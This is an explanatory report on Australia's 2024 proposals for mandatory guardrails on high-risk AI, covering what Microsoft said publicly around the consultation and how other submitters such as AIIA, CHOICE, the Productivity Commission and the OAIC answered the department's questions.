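# Microsoft's 2024 submission on Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

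## What Australia proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten legal duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence. They ranged from risk management and testing to a formal check of compliance before a system could go on the market. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked for comment, and Microsoft, which sells AI models and cloud computing in Australia, was among those that responded. Australia had no general AI law at the time. Privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law already covered AI, but existing laws mostly bound the organisations that used it and mostly applied after someone had suffered harm.

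The proposal came out of an earlier consultation, which ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were not enough, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), published in January. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more inclined to want new ones. The government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, and meanwhile to develop a voluntary standard and appoint a temporary expert group. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, grouped the possible duties under testing, transparency and accountability.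 The department's proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), kept those headings.

Comment opened on 5 September 2024 and closed at 5pm on 4 October, the deadline Husic (2024) had announced in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*. In *Taking responsibility*, written for the law firm MinterEllison, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) reported that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had published 275 submissions by 17 October. The department received over 300 in total, and most submitters agreed to publication, according to its *Published responses*. The department warned there that technical problems during the consultation might have left some submissions missing or incomplete.

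### Which AI would count as high-risk

AI could fall under the guardrails because of what people use it for, or because it is a general-purpose model. For uses, the department proposed that organisations assess their own systems, looking at intended and foreseeable uses and having regard to the risk of adverse effects on:

- (a) an individual's rights under Australian human rights law, without justification, and under Australia's international human rights obligations;
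- (b) an individual's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) an individual's legal position, including through defamation, or anything of similar significance to that person;
- (d) groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

Principle (f) is the severity and extent of those effects. It largely determines which systems count as high-risk, since almost any software that affects people poses some risk under (a) to (e). An organisation could consider who would bear the harm, how many people it would reach, how likely it was and how well existing measures reduced it.

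Most of the department's examples come from the workplace. An automated CV scanner that determines whether a person suits a job would be high-risk, because it can deny someone work and discriminate against whole groups. An automated rostering system could be high-risk if, for instance, it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that evaluates workers by monitoring their computer activity may also be high-risk if the result affects their employment. Software that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance data is unlikely to be high-risk. Using facial recognition to unlock one's own phone is not necessarily high-risk, but using it to decide who gets access to government services raises concerns under principle (c). Husic also used hiring as his simple example at the launch (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*).

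The EU and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses by area, and both lists included employment. The department worried that a list would include harmless uses within a listed area. It proposed principles, but asked whether submitters would prefer a list.

Using a definition adapted from Canada's bill, the department described a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems. It singled these models out because nobody can foresee all their uses, and by the time a particular harm is foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The category's scope is less clear. The proposals paper introduces it as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but the definition contains no test of capability, and the department proposed applying the guardrails to all GPAI models. Read literally, the proposal covers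 small, weak models as well as the most powerful ones.

### The ten guardrails

An attachment to the proposals paper divides responsibility for each guardrail between developers and deployers. Developers design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications. Deployers supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One organisation can be both.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
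|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability process | Publish governance policies, reporting lines and a compliance strategy; document staff training | Publish its own process, including who oversees and monitors the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Assess and mitigate risks; for GPAI, manage those inherent in the model, such as bias or security flaws | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of its own use and watch for unforeseen ones |
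| 3. Data governance and security | Check the quality of training and test data, track its origin, keep records and store it securely | Evaluate and safeguard any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model on measures relevant to its purpose; probe GPAI for dangerous capabilities; keep monitoring after release | Monitor the system in operation for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it, oversee it and intervene | Give overseers the skills to interpret its output and know its limits |
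| 6. Informing end-users | Build in a means of labelling AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is talking to them; make best efforts to label content |
| 7. Challenging outcomes | No duty listed | Set up an internal channel for complaints |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Tell deployers about capabilities, risks and limitations | Report adverse incidents and new risks to the developer |
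| 9. Records | Document data, design, training and testing | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Assess compliance before deployment | Possibly reassess after retraining or a change that affects compliance |

Some of the heavier duties appear only in the body of the paper. Developers would have to obtain training data legally and disclose its sources. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art GPAI model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the Australian Government. The department left open whether the developer, a third party, or a government body or regulator would carry out the conformity assessment. An organisation that passed would receive a certificate it could show the public, and would have to repeat the assessment periodically.

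That tenth guardrail is the main difference between the proposal and the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the same day for businesses to use immediately. The first nine guardrails of the two sets match closely. The standard's tenth is for organisations to engage their stakeholders and evaluate their needs, "with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness", and it involves no certificate. The department presented the standard's record-keeping, transparency and testing steps as preparation for later conformity assessments. In the mandatory proposal, engagement with affected people is expected throughout the other guardrails but is not a separate guardrail. A company could therefore truthfully say it supports "the ten guardrails" of the voluntary standard while objecting to the most demanding item in the mandatory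 set.

### Three ways to make them law

Under the domain-specific option, each agency would review its own legislation and add the guardrails where they were missing. Businesses already know these laws, and a firm in a single sector would face less duplication. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources considered it a drawback that regulators would move at different speeds and in different ways. A regulator could also impose duties before a product reaches the market only if its existing law allowed it, as the law on medicines and medical devices does.

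Under the framework option, Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single statute, but it would bind no one until other laws were amended to refer to it. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties. Definitions would be consistent across sectors, but the gaps between existing laws would remain. Developers might also remain hard to regulate, since many of those laws apply only to the businesses that use AI.

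The whole-of-economy option is a new AI Act with duties enforceable in their own right, overseen by an independent regulator (either a new body or an existing one with wider powers). The Act would apply directly to developers. To limit duplication, the department suggested that a sector's own law take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the Act's standard. It still expected the option to add complexity, and the regulator to take time and money to set up.

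The department named no preferred option, although it credited only the AI Act with full coverage and consistent enforcement. Husic told reporters that the government would choose the legal route after the consultation. When asked about fines, he said he did not want to pre-empt the consultation.

### The fit with foreign rules and standards

The most capable GPAI models mostly come from outside Australia, and the department gave this as a reason to stay close to other countries' rules. It said companies would face a lighter burden if their duties were similar everywhere. Many of the guardrails are modelled on foreign rules. The accountability process follows Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was then still a bill, and the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The rules on data, records and information for deployers each have a counterpart in the EU Act.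 The "best efforts" threshold for labelling AI-generated content resembles Canada's.

The department leaned towards Canada's approach to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models over the EU's. The Canadian bill applied its guardrails to every GPAI model. The EU sets minimum duties for all such models and adds more only for those that pose "systemic risk", which it judges by measures such as a model's complexity, test performance and number of users.

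ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for the management system through which an organisation governs its AI. It covers who is responsible for what, how to assess impacts and what to document for third parties. The department considered the standard's protocols consistent with the guardrails and pointed to it for risk management and data governance. The department also raised the possibility that Australian law might accept adherence to standards as a way of showing compliance, as the EU Act does, but it did not propose that ISO/IEC 42001 certification alone would satisfy the conformity assessment.

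### What the department asked

The paper put sixteen questions to submitters. Two concerned First Nations people and knowledge. The other fourteen bear on the matters above:

- Questions 1, 3 and 5: Do the principles capture high-risk AI, are they clear enough without a list of uses, and can they stretch to new forms such as GPAI?
- Question 4: Should the government ban any uses outright?
- Questions 6 and 7: Should the guardrails apply to all GPAI models? What should mark such a model as high-risk: the principles, a technical threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS (a measure of computation), or advice from a scientific panel or government?
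- Questions 8 and 11: Do the guardrails deal adequately with the risks, including those of GPAI, and should the government add, remove or adapt any?
- Question 10: Do they divide responsibility properly between developers and deployers?
- Question 12: How could the government lighten the burden on small and medium-sized businesses?
- Questions 13 to 16: Which legal option is best, what other limitations do the options have, which would adapt to sudden changes in technology, and where are the worst gaps in existing law?

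### An illustration: a bank ranks job applicants

The division of duties in question 10 is easier to judge with a hypothetical example, which does not come from the department. A bank ranks job applicants with a tool that its staff built on an OpenAI model, and it buys access to the model through Microsoft's cloud.

The tool resembles the department's CV scanner and would probably be high-risk because of its use, though a bank whose recruiters read every application might argue that the ranking doesn't determine anything. The OpenAI model would be covered regardless, as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model.

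OpenAI is a developer and the bank is a deployer. The bank may well be a developer too, since the definition of a developer includes those who "adapt or combine" models and applications. Microsoft is harder to classify. A deployer supplies or uses an AI *system*, and the department distinguished a system, such as the ChatGPT app, from the model it runs on. A company that sells access to a model might therefore be a deployer only if the hosted service around the model counts as a system. The department also noted an EU rule that treats a company as the developer once it substantially modifies a high-risk system or offers it under its own name, and asked for views on where to draw that line in Australia.

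In the department's description of the supply chain, a developer that offers a model through an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model running elsewhere) runs the model and keeps control of it. But Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, runs the OpenAI models in Microsoft's Foundry service. According to Microsoft's documentation, it hosts them in its own Azure cloud, where they do not interact with services that OpenAI operates. OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or the models' replies.

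With that in view, the guardrails would fall roughly as follows.

Under guardrail 1, OpenAI and the bank would each need an accountability process. It is unclear whether the bank would have to publish its own, because the department wrote in one place that organisations should publish where it is in the public interest and in another that they must publish. Under guardrail 2, OpenAI would have to address risks across all its clients' foreseeable uses, including hiring, and the bank would have to address the risk of discrimination in its own recruitment. Microsoft's duties under both guardrails would depend on which role it turned out to hold.

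**Data and testing (3 and 4).** OpenAI would be responsible for its training data, and the bank for the CVs and any past hiring records it fed in, even though those files might be stored on Microsoft's servers. OpenAI can test its model for dangerous capabilities, but it cannot know whether this tool ranks women below equally qualified men for this bank's jobs. Someone has to test for that before the tool ranks any applicants. The bank has that duty if it counts as a developer, but if it is only a deployer, the attachment just requires it to monitor the tool once it is running, which leaves a gap in testing.

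**Oversight, notice and complaints (guardrails 5, 6 and 7).** OpenAI would have to make sure recruiters can understand and override the model's output, and the bank would have to train its recruiters to do so. Microsoft's contracts already cover part of this, because they forbid customers to use its AI services for decisions that may affect employment opportunities without appropriate human oversight. The bank would have to tell applicants about the AI and take their complaints. It would also have to give rejected applicants enough information to challenge the decision meaningfully, including some that only OpenAI could supply.

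**Information and records (8 and 9).** OpenAI would describe the model's limits to deployers, and the bank would report failures to OpenAI. OpenAI would depend on those reports because it cannot see the bank's prompts, but the department did not settle whether they should go through Microsoft. The department's only remark about companies in Microsoft's position was that "there may be obligations for infrastructure providers" to share data, communicate risks or share responsibility for controls. OpenAI would keep the technical documentation and the bank would keep its records of use, but no rule covers operating records that only the cloud host holds.

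**Conformity assessment (10).** OpenAI would assess the model before deployment. The bank would need its own assessment if it counted as the tool's developer, and perhaps a new one if it retrained the model. The body of the paper says a new assessment "will be required" after retraining, but the attachment says it "may be required". It is unclear which of the three companies would have to reassess the tool if Microsoft moved the bank to a newer version of the model.

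The choice of legal option could change all of these answers. If the government wrote the guardrails only into employment and anti-discrimination law, the bank might be the only one of the three with duties. An AI Act could also cover OpenAI and Microsoft if it applied to foreign companies. A journalist asked Husic at the launch whether foreign companies would be covered, but his reply did not answer the question.

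## What Microsoft told the Australian government

Microsoft sent the department a submission, but searches did not find the text, so nothing else about it is established, including its answers to the department's sixteen questions. The submission may well be on the department's website, since most submitters agreed to publication.

Microsoft did speak about several of the same matters elsewhere, before and after the consultation. Those statements are evidence of what the company thought, or was willing to say, at the time. They can't stand in for the filing, because a company can change its mind within a year, and it writes differently for a competition regulator than for a department drafting AI rules. In order of date:

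- In 2023 Belinda Dennett, Microsoft Australia's director of corporate affairs, gave evidence to the House of Representatives economics committee, which was inquiring into competition and economic dynamism. Brookes, in *Microsoft’s warning against sovereign data and tech capability*, reported it for the news site InnovationAus.
- Early in 2024 Microsoft (2024) commented on draft industry standards from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.
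- On 16 August 2024 Microsoft executives appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. The company also made a written submission, number 158 in Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*, and later answered questions in writing.
- On 6 September 2024 Microsoft (2024) wrote to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, for its inquiry into digital platforms.
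- In December 2024 Steven Worrall, the company's managing director for Australia and New Zealand, published a post, Microsoft's *AI for Australia*.

Only the ACCC letter and Worrall's post came after the department released its proposals on 5 September 2024. The letter is dated the next day and does not mention the guardrails.

### When the government should make rules

Dennett told the House committee that Microsoft favoured starting with principles and then moving to self-regulation or co-regulation. (Under co-regulation, industry typically drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them.) Experience at that stage would show where government-led regulation belonged. She wanted the process to begin with summits and wide consultation. She also supported a sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision before permanent rules apply. She thought the biggest risk was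 a government that felt it had to "come up with the solution on its own".

That is a good reason to consult but a weaker reason to put off legislation, because a government can consult widely and then legislate. Australia's place in Dennett's sequence is also unclear. The Senate committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), recounts that the government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019 and tried them out with businesses in 2021. The principles were therefore several years old when she spoke, and the wide consultation followed in mid-2023. But the government released the detailed voluntary standard on the same day as the mandatory proposal, so companies had no time to work under it first. Someone who accepted Dennett's sequence could have supported the guardrails in 2024 as the next step or opposed them as premature.

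Dennett also said that Microsoft welcomed "sensible" regulation but that Australia already had too much overlap and too little coordination. She said technology companies had to deal with several ministers and portfolios. Of the department's three legal options, the domain-specific one, in which each agency would amend its own laws, comes closest to the problem she described. But the framework option would also leave companies answering to several regulators, and a new AI Act could add another.

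She was speaking before the department had set out these options, and Brookes reported no preference for one statute over many.

Microsoft also did not reject binding rules in principle. In online safety, where the regulator proposed adding standards to the existing industry codes, Microsoft accepted that regulatory measures have "an important role to play". It wanted the new protections to be practical, proportionate and effective.

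Microsoft's clearest call for rules on AI is in the ACCC letter, where it wrote that "concrete rules for Responsible AI behaviours should be codified and adhered to". It did not say who should codify them. Parliament, a standards body or the industry itself could do so, and an industry code of conduct would suit the approach Dennett had described. The sentence is part of a summary of Microsoft's AI Access Principles, commitments the company announced in February 2024, so it was probably not written with the guardrails in mind.

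### General-purpose models

In the ACCC letter, Microsoft described the market in ways relevant to whether the guardrails should cover all general-purpose models and what should make a model high-risk, but it did not answer either question.

According to the letter, in the first five months of 2024 the largest developers released more than 70 models, and more than 170,000 open-source models appeared on Hugging Face, a public library of models. Microsoft did not say how many of these were general-purpose. If only 2 per cent of the open-source releases were, that would be 3,400 models in five months, many of them presumably from individuals and small groups. A rule that covered every general-purpose model on offer in Australia could be very hard to enforce. This is a practical argument for some kind of threshold, although Microsoft gave the figures to show how competitive the market was.

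Microsoft wrote that distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, allows developers to make cheap models that are "often just as powerful" as far more expensive ones. If so, a threshold based on the computation used in training, such as the 10^25 FLOPS in the department's question, would miss some very capable models. Microsoft offered no measurements to support the comparison, and it had a reason to make the claim, because if companies can enter a market cheaply, that is evidence that nobody dominates it.

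Two other passages in the letter are about competition policy, though they would look like objections to the guardrails if quoted alone. Microsoft asked the ACCC to give generative AI "the room to develop and emerge", and it warned that applying regulation too broadly to emerging technologies could have unintended consequences. The warning supports a request to confine new rules to "gatekeepers", companies whose market power comes from features such as network effects. Microsoft also supported rules that would bind the app stores of Apple and Google without waiting for further harm to competition. It stood to gain from these rules because it publishes mobile games.

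So Microsoft had no general objection to preventive regulation, but its argument for exempting newer markets doesn't easily apply to safety. A company without market power may have little ability to harm competition, but a small firm's hiring tool can discriminate against applicants just as badly as a large firm's.

### Developers, deployers and hosts

Microsoft told the ACCC that it hosted over 1,600 models, along with tools for building applications on them. Brookes put Microsoft's share of the Australian cloud market at around a quarter. The department's uncertainty about how to treat companies that host other companies' models therefore mattered to Microsoft. If hosting a model made Microsoft a deployer, it could have had to monitor and keep records for a very large number of models. Otherwise, those duties would fall to the companies that made the models and the customers that used them.

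In the letter, Microsoft describes the supply chains that the law would have to deal with, but takes no view on how the law should divide these duties. Microsoft wrote that it and all but one of today's other AI companies lack some of the technology they need, from infrastructure to a way of reaching end users, and so depend on partnerships and investments. Its best-known partner was OpenAI, in which it was the largest investor, according to Regan (2024), in *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry*. For a competition regulator, this dependence is an argument for leaving such partnerships alone. For the guardrails, it means that several companies would often share responsibility for one product, and each would need information from the others.

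Microsoft added that businesses building or deploying AI applications, including in Australia, commonly use a range of models. If each switch between models required a new conformity assessment, the process could be expensive for a business that switches often.

Worrall's December post describes a real case similar to the earlier bank example. The insurer Suncorp was using OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud for a tool that brings the information on each claim into a single view. Worrall said it had shortened the life of a claim by 9 per cent. The tool may well fall outside the high-risk category if it only summarises files for a person who then reads them, but if the summaries influence whether Suncorp pays, the effect on claimants could bring it inside. Worrall did not discuss how the guardrails would apply to it.

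### Transparency and proof of compliance

In its letter to the ACCC, Microsoft wrote that governments, regulators and individuals deserve "the greatest possible visibility" into how AI works, and "provable assurances" that providers meet the highest standards of security, privacy and environmental responsibility. Taken literally, that degree of visibility would go further than the guardrails, since the supply-chain guardrail would require disclosure to deployers but not to the public.

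"Provable assurances" might suggest support for the tenth guardrail, the conformity assessment, depending on who does the proving. A company could audit itself, hire an outside assessor or submit to a regulator, and these options differ greatly in cost and in how much others should trust the result. The department had also left this choice open.

Dennett said in evidence that Microsoft had developed internal standards for privacy, cybersecurity and AI, applied them across the company and audited them regularly. In her view, building such requirements into products, and being open about it through audits, was the only way to tackle challenges as complex as AI. Internal standards could meet much of the first guardrail, on accountability. But a company can change its own standards at any time, and a job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system has no legal right to enforce them. Her evidence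 shows that Microsoft could probably meet some of the duties at modest extra cost, but not that the duties were unnecessary, least of all for companies without such standards.

Swan (2024) reported in the *Sydney Morning Herald* article *AI Chatbot Interrupts Google Executives at Senate Hearing* that senators at the inquiry questioned Microsoft's executives about energy use. Worrall agreed that AI models are "far heavier consumers of power" than earlier cloud services. He called this a fundamental problem that the industry would have to resolve, and cited Microsoft's commitment to be carbon-neutral by 2030. The department's principles for identifying high-risk AI include harm to the environment, but none of the ten guardrails limits energy use, and Worrall's answer, as Swan reported it, relied on voluntary commitments. Three days later, Worrall (2024) wrote in *What Microsoft Boss Learned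 from a Senate Grilling on AI* that technology had done most for Australia when the industry worked with legislators and policymakers "to get the settings right".

After the hearing, Microsoft sent the committee one set of written answers, to questions from Senator David Shoebridge. The committee received it on 30 August, six days before the department released its proposals. The Parliament of Australia lists six sets from Google, five from Amazon and three from Meta. In its final report, the committee criticised a "glaring absence of transparency" among developers of general-purpose models, "such as Meta, Google and Amazon", and accused them of evading questions about their training data. It did not name Microsoft there, but "such as" suggests the list may be incomplete, and the single set of answers may only mean that senators had fewer follow-up questions for Microsoft.

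### Learning from other countries

Microsoft's advice to the ACCC on regulating digital platforms differed slightly from the department's aim of keeping Australian duties close to foreign ones. The company suggested that Australia watch how overseas rules work in practice, adapt the best of them to its own market and avoid others' mistakes.

Selecting and modifying could produce better rules, but each modification also gives an international company another difference to manage. Watching also takes time. The EU AI Act had come into force only on 1 August 2024, so a government applying this advice to AI would have had little to observe by the time the consultation closed. Microsoft's advice concerned competition rules, some of which had been operating for longer, and it did not propose such a wait for AI.

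There is only indirect evidence of Microsoft's views on technical standards. The Senate committee listed Microsoft among the companies that contribute expertise to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Singapore that develops tests and standards for AI. This suggests that Microsoft was interested in common testing methods, but it does not show whether the company thought Australia should make any such test compulsory.

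### After the consultation

In November 2024 the Senate committee recommended the strongest of the department's legal options, a new law covering the whole economy. It also wanted to supplement the principles with a list of high-risk uses that explicitly included general-purpose models. In his post the following month, Worrall recalled that Microsoft had committed at the August hearing to work with the government and the industry to reduce the risks of AI, but he did not mention the committee's recommendations.

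Worrall wrote that Microsoft was "working collaboratively" with the department as it developed the guardrails, and he praised the department for an important step towards best practice in AI governance. He neither objected to mandatory duties nor endorsed any particular one. He also wrote that the Australian community "must be engaged" in the design, development and deployment of AI, which is close to the tenth guardrail of the voluntary standard. He did not mention the tenth mandatory guardrail, conformity assessment.

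He also did not repeat Dennett's view that self-regulation or co-regulation should come first. Microsoft might have changed its position, but the post was probably just not a suitable place to argue with the department about the order in which to regulate. It accompanied a Microsoft event in Sydney for more than 5,000 people, and most of it is about datacentres, training programs and customers' projects.

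## How other submitters answered the same questions

Husic released 256 submissions on 16 October 2024, Swan (2024) reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly* for the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Husic said there was overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI, but division over the approach. Three disputes matter most for a company like Microsoft, which builds AI products and hosts other companies' models: whether every general-purpose model is high-risk, who in the supply chain should carry each duty, and whether Australia needed a new Act.

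### Is every general-purpose model high-risk?

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, opposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) lists customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications as examples of potentially low-risk uses. AIIA wanted the government to focus on uses instead, with a set of principles and a short list of prohibited or restricted uses.

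A shop's chatbot may be harmless while a hospital uses the same model for something dangerous, so that example supports exempting the shop but not the model's developer. The small model is a better argument for exempting a developer, and a capability test could provide that exemption. But AIIA also criticised the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPS, saying it confuses computing power with risk and may soon be obsolete, and suggested no other way to tell powerful models from weak ones.

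AIIA also wanted to limit high-risk uses to systems that pose a clear and imminent threat of harm, with an emphasis on health and safety. The department's CV scanner might not meet that test, because wrongly rejecting an applicant deprives them of a job but doesn't threaten their health. Elsewhere, AIIA accepted that the list of uses should cover clear risks to human rights and privacy, so the scanner could still count as high-risk.

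In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the consumer group CHOICE said all general-purpose AI should count as high-risk, and asked the government to consider banning some uses of it. Its best argument, which applies to high-risk systems in general, is that deployers and users adapt AI in ways nobody foresaw, so a developer should not assume that a system will stay safe because it once met the minimum requirements. CHOICE therefore wanted explicit guidelines on when to suspend or shut down a system. The argument supports the department's reason for singling out general-purpose models and justifies some duties on developers from the start, but it does not justify applying all ten guardrails to even the weakest models.

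CHOICE also cited its early 2024 survey of 1,058 households, in which 78 per cent agreed that businesses should have to ensure an AI system is fair and safe before releasing it. The results it reported are about AI systems and products in general, so they show support for checks before release but not for any particular treatment of general-purpose models.

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, supported "meaningful obligations" on developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. But in its summary, *Mandatory Guardrails*, it argued that a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers would probably over-regulate, under-regulate or both. Documentation that is trivial for a leading AI lab could overwhelm a three-person firm that adapts a small model. A risk assessment simple enough for that firm would be inadequate for a lab whose model might help someone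 build a weapon.

The department had partly allowed for this by requiring disclosure of training runs only for the most advanced models. The other guardrails could also be more demanding for some organisations than others in practice. Still, Good Ancestors seems right to separate two questions that the department had combined: whether a developer should have duties at all, and how heavy those duties should be.

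The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, argued in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that rules based on hypothetical uses of general-purpose models would be either ineffective or too restrictive. It said governments should wait and deal with real risks as they emerge. It also wanted regulators to compare AI with what people would otherwise use. For example, they should compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver rather than with a world without road deaths.

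That comparison works well for a known use, but if nobody knows what a model will be used for, there is nothing to compare it with. The Commission itself noted that existing negligence and consumer law may be adequate where harm is reversible and a court can order compensation, but this reasoning gives less support to waiting when the harm would be irreversible.

Academics from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, proposed a middle option between these positions (Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues, 2024). The government would decide which general-purpose systems are high-risk through disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that either house of Parliament can strike down. It could then add a dangerous model without a new Act. It would still need criteria for the decision, and developers would need to know before release whether their models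 were high-risk.

The dispute has continued in the EU, where the software industry body BSA (2026) objected in September 2026 to draft guidelines that, by its account, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider prevents every potential high-risk use downstream.

### Who should carry each duty?

AIIA thought the department's definitions of developer and deployer overlapped. An ordinary end-user could count as a deployer, and a deployer whose outputs went back into training could become a developer. In the short term, it preferred to divide responsibility through procurement and contracts. Contracts can be precise, but a small customer may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and a job applicant is not a party to the contract.

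BSA (2024) sent the department its comments on 3 October. A year later, in a submission to a Productivity Commission inquiry, BSA (2025) described three roles:

- A developer designs a system specifically for high-risk use, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or modifies another system so that it becomes high-risk.
- A deployer uses a high-risk system.
- An integrator connects customers to another company's general-purpose model through its own platform, or builds such a model into a product without substantially modifying it.

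Under these definitions, the bank that ranks job applicants in the earlier example would have most of the responsibility. It is both developer and deployer because it designed the ranking tool and uses it. Microsoft, which provides access to the OpenAI model, would be an integrator. BSA thought integrators were well placed to pass on non-sensitive information about changes they make to a model, but an integrator that makes no changes may have little to pass on. OpenAI designed its model for general use and fits none of the three roles, although BSA did not present them as a complete list.

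The integrator role would resolve much of the department's uncertainty about companies that host models. But the bank would be responsible for a system whose main component it cannot inspect, so it would need information that these definitions do not require OpenAI to provide. BSA's 2025 comments are not evidence of what it told the department in 2024.

The Human Technology Institute, at the University of Technology Sydney, addressed each guardrail in turn. In its submission, Farthing, Perry, Sacher and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers initially test a system for the general contexts they design it for, then guarantee its performance under stated terms of use. Deployers could rely on the guarantee if they kept to those terms. A deployer that significantly altered the model or used it for something else would have to run its own tests.

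This would suit a company that sells a finished CV scanner. It would also help close the testing gap in the bank example. With a general-purpose model, though, who has to test depends on the terms of use. A developer could avoid testing for hiring by leaving hiring out of its terms, and the bank would then have to do the testing.

The Institute and AIIA also disagreed about training data. AIIA argued that disclosing sources and datasets would expose trade secrets without helping deployers judge whether a model suited their purpose. It considered testing the model's outputs a better check. The Institute wanted developers to give deployers at least enough information to check that the data had a lawful origin.

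The Institute's example was Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from images scraped from the web. In 2021 Australia's Information Commissioner found that the company had breached privacy law, and then that the Australian Federal Police had also breached it by using the tool. Output tests would not have prevented this, because a tool can identify faces accurately and still depend on data collected unlawfully. AIIA's argument does not address this concern about legality, though it may be right that datasets are of little use in judging performance. Developers might satisfy the concern by summarising their sources, without handing over the data.

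AIIA and the Institute both thought that AI auditing was immature, but they disagreed about conformity assessment. AIIA asked the government not to require third-party audits, citing the lack of agreed professional standards for auditors and of any body to enforce them. The Institute considered self-assessment alone insufficient, and suggested that independent auditors assess most high-risk systems and a regulator assess the riskiest.

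The Institute's own example, a 2021 New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring algorithms, shows a risk in its proposal. Later studies reported that companies sidestepped the requirements and did not publish poor results, so an early audit mandate can produce little real scrutiny. But this behaviour is also a reason to doubt that companies should assess themselves. A government could first settle what auditors should measure, then require independent audits and make companies publish the results.

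The Productivity Commission proposed a more general rule that parties should be accountable where their own decisions can effectively manage the risk. Developers influence the quality of the technology, while users influence where it is deployed and with what safeguards. Under this rule, a host such as Microsoft would likely have duties over matters such as security and operating records, but not over training data it never handled. The rule is less useful for monitoring after release, where control is shared. The Institute compared developers to car makers, who remain responsible for safety problems after a sale, but accepted that a developer can see only part of what its customers do.

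### Did Australia need a new Act?

The Tech Council of Australia, another industry association, supported the release of the proposals. In *TCA Summary*, a September briefing for members, it favoured options that draw on established regulators. Its submission, as Swan quoted it, opposed both an overarching AI Act and a single AI regulator. It argued that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly", isolate expertise and discourage the rest of government from building its own.

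The point about expertise is serious, because a hospital regulator will have to understand AI whatever Parliament does. But it is a stronger argument against a new regulator than against a new statute, because an existing regulator could enforce the statute.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, preferred the framework option. It thought the domain-specific option would leave gaps and limit regulators to their current powers. It doubted that a standalone AI regulator could work well across so many fields, since the data guardrail alone involves privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law. A new regulator could also confuse people about where to complain. OAIC had an interest in the outcome, because the framework option would keep it in the position it described as "in many ways the default regulator of AI".

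The framework option would not remove the confusion over complaints. A rejected job applicant might have a case under privacy, discrimination or employment law, each with a different regulator. The OAIC recognised that regulators would need a strong coordinating mechanism, and pointed to a British forum of digital regulators that has its own chief executive and staff. The OAIC also suggested strengthening the underlying laws before making the guardrails enforceable, which could delay enforceable duties for a long time.

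The Australian Academy of Science wanted an AI Act. Its *Submission on the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) argues that a single Act would give developers consistent rules across the economy, and that an independent regulator could adapt as the technology changed. The Academy conceded that an Act would take the longest to implement, and called the delay a substantial risk because the guardrails were urgent. Its case therefore depends on whether the government could introduce some duties sooner.

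Angus and colleagues proposed putting the basic guardrails in an Act and the details in instruments that are easier to change. Public-sector uses could face stricter standards immediately, and some heavily regulated sectors could be exempt. A central AI body, not necessarily a permanent one, would keep the system up to date. AIIA and the Productivity Commission both worried that an Act would become obsolete, and this proposal deals with much of that concern. It is less helpful to businesses that want certainty, because rules that a government can easily change are harder to plan around.

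The Productivity Commission would first ask whether existing law deals with a risk. If not, the government should try to clarify or amend that law, and add new regulation only where the benefits exceed the costs. The Commission said this approach ruled out a new AI Act, because an Act would overlap with other laws and courts would need time to interpret it. It answered the objection that existing regulators might neglect AI by saying that governments can give them more resources.

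More resources do not give a regulator power over a developer that its statute does not cover. The Commission's method depends on knowing where the gaps in existing law are, yet the Commission did not answer the department's question about which gaps are worst. ASIC, the corporate and financial regulator, favoured the domain-specific and framework options in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), but acknowledged that an Act might regulate AI supply chains more efficiently.

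Support for an Act also came from outside academia. CHOICE wanted one, with an AI Commissioner to enforce it, as did the Australian Human Rights Commission (2024), in *Guardrails for High-risk AI*. The Human Technology Institute thought either a framework law or an AI Act would work if carefully drafted.

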